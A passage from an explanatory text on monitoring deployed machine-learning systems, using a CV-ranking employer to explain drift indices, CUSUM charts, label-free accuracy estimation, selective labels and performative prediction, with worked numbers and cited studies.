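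A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. By that rule, 0.23 warrants a closer look but no drastic action. The index doesn't show the direction of the change, since it would also be 0.23 if 40% of applications had been in the highest band. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) suggests a measure that is easier to explain, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here that gives 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%, the share of the distribution that has not moved.

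The limits of 0.1 and 0.25 have a weak basis. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (2020), point out that banks use them without considering how often the limits give false alarms or miss real changes. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces some PSI, and the amount depends on the number of cases and bands. With 50 applications in four equal bands, it exceeds 0.1 about one time in six, and with ten bands, more than eight times in ten. With a month's 1,667 applications in four bands, it seldom exceeds 0.005.

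Simulation gives a better limit. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to draw many random samples from the reference distribution, each the same size as the current sample, and calculate the index for each. The limit is the index value that only 5% of the samples exceed.

With large samples, however, a change can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In one of their examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard significance test rejects the hypothesis of no change (p = 0.15%), though hardly anyone would want an alert about it. As with the limit for sensitivity, the employer has to allow for both chance and how large a change must be to matter to it.

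The PSI also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period but not the other, which can easily happen with narrow bands or rare file formats. The employer can merge bands or switch to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

The result also depends on the reference period. Suppose the shift in the table happens evenly over 15 months. If the employer compares each month with the one before, the PSI never exceeds 0.002. If it keeps last year's distribution as a fixed reference, the PSI passes 0.1 in the eleventh month. But a fixed reference may cause an alert every summer when new graduates apply. Comparing each month with the same month of the reference year accounts for the season, but the samples are smaller.

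Even a real shift has several possible explanations. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit score that counts recent enquiries about a customer. If a new lender checks the whole population for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. The employer's low scores might likewise come from an advertising campaign that attracted less experienced applicants, or from software that garbles their CVs. Charts of the inputs can help separate these explanations. They can also reveal changes that cancel out in the score, such as when applicants have less experience but better qualifications.

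### Error rates when the truth arrives

Deployers can compare observed with expected behaviour more directly when ground truth becomes available. In the acceptance test, 244 of the 400 highest-ranked applications were unsuitable, so the reference error rate among forwarded applications is 61%. The rate is high because the employer forwards 2,000 people to find fewer than 800 suitable ones. If recruiters judge forwarded applications by the same definition of suitable, the employer can track this rate over time.

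About 167 applications reach the recruiters each month. If they find 112 (67%) unsuitable, the approximate 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 60% to 74%. This includes the reference value of 61%, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. If the rate stays at 67% for a quarter, with 500 applications, the interval narrows to 63–71% and no longer includes the reference value. The employer should then investigate, but not treat the decline as certain, because the reference value comes from a sample of only 400 and could be off by about five points.

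This error rate concerns only the applications that the system forwarded. It contains no information about suitable people among the other 18,000.

### Small shifts that last: the CUSUM chart

If the error rate jumps in the first week of a quarter, a quarterly check won't detect it until the quarter ends. But a single week has only about 38 forwarded applications, enough to reveal only a very large change. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from the expected rate across weeks. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial quality control.

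At the reference rate of 61%, recruiters would find on average 23.2 of 38 applications unsuitable, with a standard deviation of 3.0. For each week t, the employer converts the observed number xₜ into standard deviations, zₜ = (xₜ − 23.2)/3.0, and updates a running total that starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k is normally half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. With k = 0.5, the chart is tuned to detect a rise of one standard deviation, from 61% to about 69% unsuitable. Weeks near the reference value lower the total, but it can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't offset later bad ones. The software raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

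Suppose recruiters find 25, 27, 26, 28, 27 and 28 unsuitable applications in six successive weeks. The total after each week is 0.1, 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.3, so it crosses a threshold of 4 in the sixth week. No single week crosses the common limit of three standard deviations, which is 32 applications.

A higher h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The figures below assume that the weekly numbers are independent and roughly normally distributed.

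| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | About 2 years | 6 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | About 6 years | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | About 18 years | 10 weeks |
| Single week above three standard deviations | About 14 years | 44 weeks |

The CUSUM detects a lasting shift of this size far sooner than the single-week limit does. If the error rate suddenly jumped to 95%, both would raise an alarm almost at once, so it would be reasonable for many teams to run both. The system ranks about 3,100 applications during an eight-week delay, and the employer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

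### What many charts cost

Monitoring software makes it easy to add charts. The employer might follow ten quantities for each of its three job types and for all of them combined, or 40 charts in all. If it checks them daily and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, it will get an average of two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. At half an hour each, investigating them would take one person about nine working weeks. More likely, people will stop reading the alerts. Naveed and colleagues found complaints about alert quality or how thresholds were set in 15 of their sources, and they warn that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more investigation without improving the response.

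Stricter limits reduce false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% a day across 40 charts, the employer sets each chart's limits to give it a 0.125% chance. However, stricter limits also mean that the employer detects fewer real changes promptly. The table shows this effect for independent charts when one of them shifts by three standard deviations.

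| Aim | Limit for each chart | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the shift on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance per check | 2.0 standard deviations | 730 | 85% |
| 5% chance per day, all charts together | 3.2 standard deviations | 18 | 41% |
| 5% chance per year, all charts together | 4.6 standard deviations | Almost none | 5% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a milder method, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It helps most when a fault affects several charts at once, because the limit for each chart then loosens. On a day without a fault, it is about as strict as the Bonferroni correction.

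In practice, charts are seldom independent. One broken file converter can change text length, language, average score and PSI for every job type, so recruiters receive twenty messages about a single fault. Grouping alerts that start together would help, though Naveed and colleagues list merging such alerts among the unsolved problems. The employer can also avoid many of these messages by limiting immediate alerts to the few charts that justify them, such as unranked applications and empty texts, and reviewing the rest once a month.

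### What this monitoring catches, and the evidence that it works

Automatic comparisons are good at finding sudden faults that affect many cases. If a software update makes two-column CVs unreadable and 30% of applicants use that layout, the number of applications without usable text rises from at most one or two of the 55 on an ordinary day to about 16. The employer can see this from a simple count, and if it has logged the software version, it can find the cause within the hour. The same applies to a feed that stops, a date format that changes or a form field that suddenly stays empty.

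*Monitoring Feature Attributions*, a 2021 Google blog post, gives a good example of a fault that caused no crash and that software found by comparing current behaviour with a baseline. In October 2019, an engineer on a large recommendation model received an alert that one of its inputs had lost much of its influence on the predictions. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Another team produced that input, and a migration of its infrastructure had left the value missing in many cases. The engineer retrained the model, and two other inputs largely took over the role of the missing one. The post also advertises Google's monitoring service, and companies rarely publicise the faults their alerts missed.

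Systematic evidence on monitoring is limited. Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 have no formal evaluation, and 42 of the 45 come from outside the academic literature, mostly from tool vendors' websites. Another 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, 22 using a fixed dataset and two a user study. Only nine evaluated monitoring in live production, even though the review excluded approaches without any evidence of use in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 44 studies on putting responsible-AI principles into practice, with many proposing designs or prototypes and fewer testing them under realistic conditions.

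A tool may work even if nobody has evaluated it, and simple functions, such as counting empty files, need no trial. The lack of evaluation matters more for claims that a drift score reveals worse decisions or that a dashboard helps people act sooner. Existing evaluations mostly measure detection accuracy and computing speed, and seldom the effect on the business or on the people who receive the alerts.

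Naveed and colleagues also sorted the sources by the part of the system they monitor. They distinguish five layers:

- the preparation of data
- the model's path from input to output
- the steps of AI agents
- the computing infrastructure
- the application and business process in which people use the output

Most sources focus on the model's path from input to output. None covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. A CV-ranking system without agents has only four layers, but the employer may still struggle to find one product that covers them all.

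This makes causes hard to find. Thirty-one sources report difficulty locating a fault among connected components, more than report any other problem. Software handles most detection and alerting, but people still do much of the investigation. In the example of the unreadable CVs, the provider might notice falling scores on its servers and spend days examining a model that works, because the faulty converter runs on the employer's side.

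## Why inputs and outputs alone do not show whether the system is right

A broken file converter leaves a trace in the logs because the CVs suddenly contain less text. Some failures leave no trace, as can happen when the job changes but the applications stay the same.

### Two worlds with identical logs

Suppose 5,000 of the employer's 20,000 applications are for accounting jobs, and it forwards the top 500. Last year 350 of the 5,000 applicants were suitable, and 300 of those were among the 500 forwarded. So 60% of forwarded accounting candidates were suitable, compared with 39% across all job types in the acceptance test.

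Then the employer buys bookkeeping software. Its accountants now spend less time entering invoices and more time explaining figures to managers. Nobody rewrites the job advertisement, so the same kinds of people apply and the system gives them the same scores. Again, 350 of the 5,000 applicants are suitable, but some of them would not have been suitable before, and only 150 of the 350 reach the top 500. The share of forwarded candidates who are suitable drops to 30%, and sensitivity drops from 86% to 43%.

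If the employer had never bought the software, the CVs, scores, ranks and response times would be the same. Every chart of them would be too, including the PSI and any control chart of the scores.

The general argument needs three symbols. X is the input, f(X) is the system's output and Y is the correct answer, here whether the applicant is suitable. Accuracy, in the sense of the share of correct outputs, is

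accuracy = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y = f(x) | x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs. P(x) is how often an input occurs, and the second factor is the probability that the system's output for that input is correct. The employer can estimate P(x) from the logs, which also contain f(x) but nothing about Y. Recording the outputs as well as the inputs doesn't help, because a fixed model's output follows from its input. In the example, the share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 89% entirely because of a change in the second factor, which the employer cannot see.

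No alarm that uses only inputs and outputs can solve this, because it receives the same data in both worlds and so goes off equally often in both. If the employer sets it to give a false alarm in 5% of months, it will detect the changed job in 5% of months, which is no better than chance. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves this for models that rank company shares. Collecting more inputs without correct answers would not help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that they only make the estimate of P(x) more precise. Even with five million applications, the employer couldn't tell which world it was in.

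*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this on two kinds of risk decision. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, every indicator showed exactly zero change in every time window. This result adds little to the proof because none of the indicators used outcomes, so it was certain in advance.

### Which kinds of change the logs can show

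Statisticians classify changes by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y has shifted. The definitions below follow *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the employer | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) | A campaign attracts more graduates, and a graduate with a given CV is as likely to be suitable as before | A change in the inputs |
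| Label shift | P(Y), the share of each correct answer | P(X given Y) | A competitor closes, and more suitable people apply, with CVs like those of earlier suitable applicants | Usually a change in the inputs, but not its cause |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the correct answer for a given input | P(X) | The accounting job changes while the same people apply | Nothing |

Some researchers use "concept drift" for any change in P(Y given X), even if the inputs change too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls that combination mixture drift and counts it among the changes that software can detect without correct answers. However, the software detects only the change in the inputs. If the employer advertised the new accounting job differently, its charts would show the change in applicants but not how much worse the ranking had become.

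Inputs can also change without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the employer starts advertising in a second city, and the share of forwarded applicants who live there rises from 20% to 50%. The PSI for place of residence is 0.42, above the usual limit of 0.25. If 39% of the forwarded applicants from each city are suitable, precision stays at 39% and the ranking is as good as before. When the accounting job changed, precision halved even though the PSI was zero.

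Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, note that teams without correct answers to compare against have traditionally watched for shifts in the data and hoped that these indicated shifts in performance. When the data shifts but performance does not, a drift alert may lead a team to spend money retraining a model that was working.

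### Estimating accuracy from old answers and new inputs

Several methods try to estimate accuracy directly from old cases whose correct answers are known and new cases whose correct answers are unknown. Each method replaces the missing factor in the formula with an assumption.

**Importance weighting** counts old cases more heavily if cases like them have become more common. The employer has 400 forwarded applications from its acceptance test, of which 156 (39%) were suitable. Suppose that 160 of the 400 applicants had done similar work before and 96 of those (60%) were suitable, while of the other 240 only 60 (25%) were. This quarter, half of the forwarded applicants have such experience, up from 40%. Each old case gets the weight

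w(x) = P_now(x) / P_old(x)

which is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for experienced applicants and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for the others. The estimate is the weighted share of correct selections, (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if selection i was correct and 0 if not. Here it is (1.25 × 96 + 0.83 × 60)/400, or about 42.5%.

When applications have dozens of characteristics, nobody can count the types by hand. The employer can instead train a second model to distinguish new applications from old ones. If that model gives an old application a probability h of being new, the application's weight is h/(1 − h), multiplied by the number of old applications and divided by the number of new ones.

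The method assumes covariate shift, which here means that 60% of experienced applicants are still suitable. Every kind of current applicant must also appear among the old cases, because otherwise the weight's denominator is zero. If a few old cases receive very large weights, the estimate depends on a handful of people.

Under label shift, the same logs imply a very different precision. In the acceptance test, 62% of the suitable applicants and 26% of the unsuitable ones had experience. If those two shares have stayed constant, experienced people can make up half of this quarter's forwarded applicants only if about 67% of those forwarded are suitable. So precision is 42.5% or 67%, depending on which kind of shift occurred, and we cannot tell which from the inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use an abstract version of this example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution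 Performance*. They prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave exactly one possibility for P(Y given X). No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

**Confidence-based estimation** uses the system's own probabilities. The employer first checks them against old cases and corrects them until they are calibrated. The estimated precision is then the average score of the forwarded applicants:

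estimated precision = (1/n) Σ sᵢ

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the average score is an unbiased estimate of the share of correct cases if the scores are calibrated on the new cases. Calibrated means that 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are correct, and likewise for every other score. The average score then equals the share of correct cases.

This method gives the employer an estimate of how many suitable people the system rejected without anyone reading their applications, but small errors in the calibration of low scores can change that estimate greatly. If the 2,000 forwarded applicants have an average probability of 39% and the 18,000 rejected ones an average of 1.2%, the estimates are 780 suitable people forwarded and 216 missed, and the sensitivity is 78%. If the true average among the rejected is 2.2%, the system missed 396 people and its sensitivity is 66%. The calibration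 error is only one percentage point, which few people would notice on a chart, but it overstates the sensitivity by twelve points.

In the changed-job example, the scores of the 500 forwarded accountants would average 0.6 in both worlds, so the estimate would be 60% even in the world where the true figure was 30%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) likewise warns that this kind of estimate may understate a change in performance under concept drift, and reports lower accuracy in preliminary experiments with such drift.

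**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)**, which Garg and colleagues introduced, does not require the scores to be probabilities. The employer looks for a threshold t at which the share of old cases scoring below t equals the known error rate:

share of old cases with s(x) < t = error rate on old cases

It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new cases that score below the same t. In the acceptance test, 244 of the 400 forwarded applicants were unsuitable, so t lies between the 244th and 245th lowest scores. If 55% of this quarter's forwarded applicants score below t, the estimated error rate is 55% and the estimated precision is 45%. The estimate is correct if the share of applicants scoring below t equals the share who are unsuitable, even if they are not the same applicants.

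The assumption is that the threshold that fitted the old data also fits the new data. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with two features, where one always indicates the right answer and the other is a misleading clue that becomes more or less common. They also show how a small change to that model makes the estimate wrong.

### How well the estimates have done

Garg and colleagues tested ATC in 2022 on image and text classifiers. They changed the test data in various ways, estimated the classifiers' accuracy without using the correct answers, and compared the estimates with the actual accuracy. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for some of these tests, all with recalibrated models.

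| Test data | Error of average confidence | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs from a new collection | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, subgroups seen in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, subgroups not seen in training | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, subgroups not seen in training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC beat the older methods in most of the tests, often by a factor of two to four. It did worst where the new data contained subgroups that the model had never seen. An employer faces a similar situation when it starts to receive applications from people with a new kind of qualification. An estimate that could be off by 11 or 18 points is too imprecise to check a limit set three points below the reference value.

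Later tests did not confirm ATC's lead. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated a gradual fall in accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%, using batches of 100 and 500 predictions, which are closer to what a deployer sees. The plain average of the scores followed the true accuracy, while ATC underestimated it by a growing margin. This comparison favoured the average because the researchers generated data with calibrated scores. They conclude from their wider experiments that the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the case.

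In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on over 900 combinations of models and US census data. Their own method, PAPE, weights the old cases as in importance weighting, uses them to recalibrate the scores, and averages the recalibrated scores. They measured errors in units of the chance variation between batches of 2,000 cases. For accuracy, the average error was 0.97 for PAPE, 1.04 for importance weighting and 1.08 for simple recalibrated confidence. Assuming that nothing had changed since the last test gave 1.62, and ATC was little better at 1.58. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.8 even for a stable model, so the best methods removed much of the avoidable error.

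That is an achievement, but the test suited the method, because census data presumably change slowly from year to year. Białek and colleagues state that PAPE may fail under concept drift or when new kinds of input appear. Some of the researchers work for NannyML, which develops monitoring software that uses such estimates.

Most work from 2026 aims to make the estimates less dependent on the model's own confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that average confidence was more sensitive to shifts than a method that compares the new outputs with the shares of each class in the training data. Most of that method's errors stayed below ten percentage points, though it depends on those shares remaining a good guide. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates each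 class separately, which helps when one class is rare, as suitable applicants are at one in twenty.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) brings in an outside model and measures how far the monitored model agrees with a blend of the two. This adds information missing from the employer's own traffic, and the method made consistent gains in tests. But the outside model would not account for a change in the accounting job unless somebody supplied that information. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about the source of a change, although a population change and a data fault can occur together. For example, the employer might well get more graduates in the same month that its converter starts losing text.

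### The case for early warnings

People who use these methods generally know about the impossibility results. They reply that correct answers come late, and that an imperfect signal this week may be more useful than a reliable one next year. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) makes this argument for monitoring inputs before the correct answers arrive. A change in the inputs can be an early sign that the relation between inputs and correct answers is changing too.

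The two worlds with identical logs are a limiting case, because real changes seldom leave the inputs completely unchanged. An employer that redefines its accounting job will often rewrite the advertisement eventually, and then different people apply. Gradual changes can also be visible in the inputs while they are under way. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes cases in which the correct answers change and the inputs look the same at the beginning and the end but different in between. If two clusters of applicants slowly exchange places, software that follows the clusters month by month may be able to trace the exchange, provided that each cluster keeps its correct answer as it moves.

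An alert gives the employer a good reason to have someone read applications sooner than planned, since a false alert wastes only a few hours. The absence of alerts is a much weaker reason to stop reading them, because concept drift can occur without triggering any. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation* similarly argues that monitoring without labels can find signs of degradation, such as shifting scores or growing disagreement between models, but cannot guarantee that it finds every kind. The employer should therefore check some of the system's outputs against correct answers on a fixed schedule and use alerts only to add checks.

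### Testing with few labels

Dolin and colleagues argue for building monitoring around such checks. Their position paper on predictive medical AI proposes a framework but does not try it out in a hospital. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. They think existing checks are too often manual, sporadic and based on averages.

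They propose treating each monitoring question as a statistical test with a stated rate of false alarms and, ideally, of missed changes. They keep two questions apart:

- Have the data changed? The hypothesis to be tested is that the old and new distributions are the same.
- Has performance fallen by more than an acceptable amount τ? The hypothesis is M_old − M_new ≤ τ, where M is a measure such as sensitivity.

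The performance test can also compare the new figure with a fixed minimum, such as the employer's 75%. Without labels, a team can answer only the data question, and only for the inputs. A team that waited for the inputs to shift before testing performance would never test the changed accounting job.

Dolin and colleagues recommend comparing current performance with earlier performance to show that it has been sustained. But in their test, performance counts as acceptable unless the data show otherwise, so a hospital with very few labels would nearly always pass. To show sustained performance, a deployer would have to reverse the hypotheses and assume an unacceptable decline until the data ruled it out.

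Since labels are expensive, much of the paper concerns ways to use fewer. One is to label the most informative cases. The employer could have recruiters read more of the applications just below the cut-off, where a change in the ranking might show first. These applicants are not typical of the 18,000, so the employer would have to adjust for the uneven selection when calculating an overall figure. Another way is to use an early outcome in place of a late one, as hospitals do when they count readmissions within 30 days instead of 90. The employer might use a review after a new employee's first month instead of the first year. But the link between the early and late outcomes can weaken over time, so somebody has to check that as well.

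The authors also consider two alternatives to statistical tests. A model that learns continually could adapt to drift by itself, but it needs frequent labels, and its constant changes make it hard to audit. Bayesian methods for finding when a change happened depend on prior assumptions that clinics can seldom supply. A good argument for statistical tests is that they are easier to explain to a regulator and have known error rates, but they do not solve the shortage of labels, which the authors list as an open problem.

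### When the deployer's own records are enough

For some systems, the correct answers become known without extra work, so the deployer can calculate the error rate. If the employer used a model to forecast how many applications it would receive next week, it would know the right number a week later. Kivimäki and colleagues give the example of predicting tomorrow's share prices.

Comparing the system's outputs with correct answers shows whether the system is right only if the answers arrive while there is still time to act on them. They must also cover all cases or a random sample, and there must be enough of them to distinguish a real decline from chance. The system's output must not influence what counts as correct. The answers must reflect what the deployer wants now, which may have changed since it defined correct behaviour.

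The accounting example meets some of these conditions. About 42 forwarded accounting applications reach the recruiters each month. In the unchanged world they would find about 25 suitable candidates, and in the changed world 12 or 13. Chance moves the number by only about three in a typical month, so one month of the recruiters' judgements could probably distinguish the two worlds, which five million logged scores could not. This works only if the recruiters know about the new job, because if they still judge by the old checklist, they will keep finding about 25.

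Even well-informed recruiters would not see the suitable accountants whom the system rejected, although there would now be 200 of them instead of 50.

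## Outcomes that the deployer's decisions hide or change

The employer never interviews those 200 accountants, so it never learns that they could have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the true outcome is known only for cases decided one way. Some decisions also change the outcome itself, so even the known outcomes can be misleading.

### One dashboard, two sensitivities

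Suppose the employer had skipped its acceptance test and knew only what it learned in live use. Suppose also that recruiters found 1,200 of the year's 2,000 forwarded candidates suitable, so precision was 60%. Nobody assessed the 18,000 rejected applicants, so the dashboard would be the same whether 2% or 10% of them were suitable. At 2%, the system missed 360 suitable people and its sensitivity was 1,200/1,560, or about 77%. At 10%, it missed 1,800 and its sensitivity was 1,200/3,000, or 40%.

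If r is the unknown share of suitable people among the rejected, then

sensitivity = 1,200 / (1,200 + 18,000r)

The records are compatible with any r from 0 to 1, and so with any sensitivity from 100% down to 6%. Both extremes are implausible, but the reasons for ruling them out must come from outside the records. Waiting doesn't help, because after ten years the employer would have 180,000 unassessed rejections.

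Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants have taken career breaks, and 15% of each group is suitable. The system forwards 20 of the 1,000, of whom 12 are suitable, and 1,980 of the other 19,000, of whom 1,188 are suitable. Precision is 60% in both groups, so a chart of precision by group would show no difference. But the system finds only 8% of the suitable people with career breaks and 42% of the suitable people without them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that selection rates do not depend on correct answers. The employer can therefore see that the system forwards 2% of one group and 10% of the other, but not whether that difference is justified.

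Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when only some patients receive the test that determines whether they have a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites later work by Corbin and colleagues, who found that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort estimates of how well it performs on the patients it is meant for.

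### Contraction: borrowing outcomes from a lenient judge

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named the problem and proposed a partial solution. Its main example is bail, where American judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Courts can see whether released defendants return, but nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned if released.

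The problem affects only one kind of disagreement between an AI system and the people making the decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it as a student consultant to a company that made small loans. He could check whether borrowers had repaid when the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more generous, because no loan had been made.

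Lakkaraju and her colleagues use only the side with data. Their method, contraction, works like this:

1. Take all the cases of the most lenient judge, say 1,000 defendants, of whom the judge released 900.
2. Sort the 900 by the risk that the model predicts.
3. To imitate a stricter judge who releases 800, move the 100 riskiest people from "released" to "jailed".
4. Count the failures among the remaining 800, divide by 1,000, and compare the result with the failure rate of real judges who release 80%.

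The model only adds people to those already jailed, so every outcome needed to evaluate it is on record. The method requires judges who differ in leniency and hear similar cases. Assigning cases at random would ensure that they are similar. The method's developers tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Within the same court and period, defendants' recorded characteristics seemed unrelated to their judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released about 61%. Compared with the most lenient fifth, the stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing defendants in order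 of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while jailing only 6.3 percentage points more than the most lenient fifth did.

The study's best-known estimate is that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people. That estimate is less secure, because it also involves releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. If judges jailed someone because of courtroom behaviour that no database records, the released defendants may not be comparable. The researchers report that the result held under fairly extreme assumptions about such factors. Contraction depends less on unrecorded factors but isn't immune to them. If the most lenient judges are unusually good at spotting who will return to court, the people they release are safer than their records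 suggest, and the comparison overstates the model's benefit.

### Where contraction fails, and what came after

The employer could try contraction on last year's applications, which recruiters sorted by hand, provided that the applications were assigned to recruiters at random. If the most lenient recruiter invited 20% of applicants, the employer could test how well the system picks the best half of those. It would still have no outcomes for the 80% whom even this recruiter rejected, so it could not calculate sensitivity. Contraction does not work on applications received once the ranking is live, because one rule with one cut-off then makes all the rejections and there is no more lenient decision-maker to provide the missing outcomes.

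Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, so the court records contain outcomes for nearly every type of defendant, although nobody knows everything the judges considered. The employer, by contrast, has all of its ranking system's inputs on record, at least in principle, but has no outcomes for applicants below the cut-off. Standard corrections give more weight to the kinds of people who seldom receive an outcome. They assume that everyone had some chance of receiving one, which is false for applicants below the employer's cut-off. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable under selective labels.

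Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that an applicant whom several decision-makers consistently reject is unsuitable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this approach. The paper itself uses the differences between decision-makers to train a model, whereas earlier work had mostly evaluated existing models. Unanimous rejection is sometimes good evidence, but if all the recruiters undervalue applicants who have taken career breaks, the assumption treats their shared prejudice as ground truth.

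Other work gives a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases where the decision-maker knew more than the records contain. It obtains exact estimates only by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that everyone had a real chance of selection. The width of a range is often easy to work out. For example, if a new version of the ranking would forward 300 people whom the present version rejects, between 0 and 300 of them might be suitable. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks which hidden outcomes are most worth revealing, based on how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

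### When a good warning looks like a mistake

A hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted learns the outcome for nearly everyone, but its staff change those outcomes by acting on the predictions. When a correct warning leads to extra care that keeps the patient well, the hospital's records show the warning as false. This effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts is called performativity.

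Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 100 of the flagged patients and 40 of the other 800 would return within 30 days. A follow-up appointment prevents 60% of returns. The table shows what the hospital would measure, depending on how many flagged patients its staff follow up.

| Flagged patients followed up | Flagged patients who return | All patients who return | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity |
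|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 140 | 50% | 71% |
| Half, chosen at random | 70 | 110 | 35% | 64% |
| All | 40 | 80 | 20% | 50% |

The same model flags the same people in every row. The better the staff act on its warnings, the fewer patients return to hospital and the lower the model's precision. A control chart of precision would therefore raise an alarm while care was improving. If the staff later stopped acting on the warnings, precision would rise back to 50% and the chart would show a recovery, even though 60 more patients in every 1,000 were returning to hospital.

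Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of a lender that charges risky borrowers more interest, which may push them into default. Recruiters who see that an applicant ranked first may read the CV more generously, in which case part of the employer's 60% precision comes from the ranking's influence on recruiters. In the worst cases, nobody can ever learn the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies prognosis after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions can make it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. It evaluates predictions for those patients separately, against experts' guesses.

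### Retraining on outcomes that the model produced

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, turned this into a general theory. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that best fits a given set of data. When predictions influence outcomes, the data depend on which model is used, so "best fit" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit for the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once in use, would have a lower error on the data that resulted. The stable and optimal models are generally different.

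In the hospital, the model starts by predicting a 50% risk for the flagged patients. The staff follow up everyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%, and 20% of the flagged patients return. The hospital retrains the model on these records, and it now predicts 20% for the same kind of patient. That is below 30%, so these patients get no follow-up, and half of them return. The next retraining puts the prediction back at 50%, and it will keep alternating for as long as the hospital retrains. If the threshold were 15% instead, the prediction would settle at 20%, which would be correct for patients who receive follow-up. A manager who mistook it for their risk *without* follow-up might cancel the appointments.

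According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard proofs that retraining settles down apply only if changing the model changes the data little, compared with how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. The hospital doesn't meet this condition, because moving a prediction from 29% to 31% changes a patient's care completely. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) lists extensions of these results to cases where several models retrain at once and where users lose trust after bad predictions.

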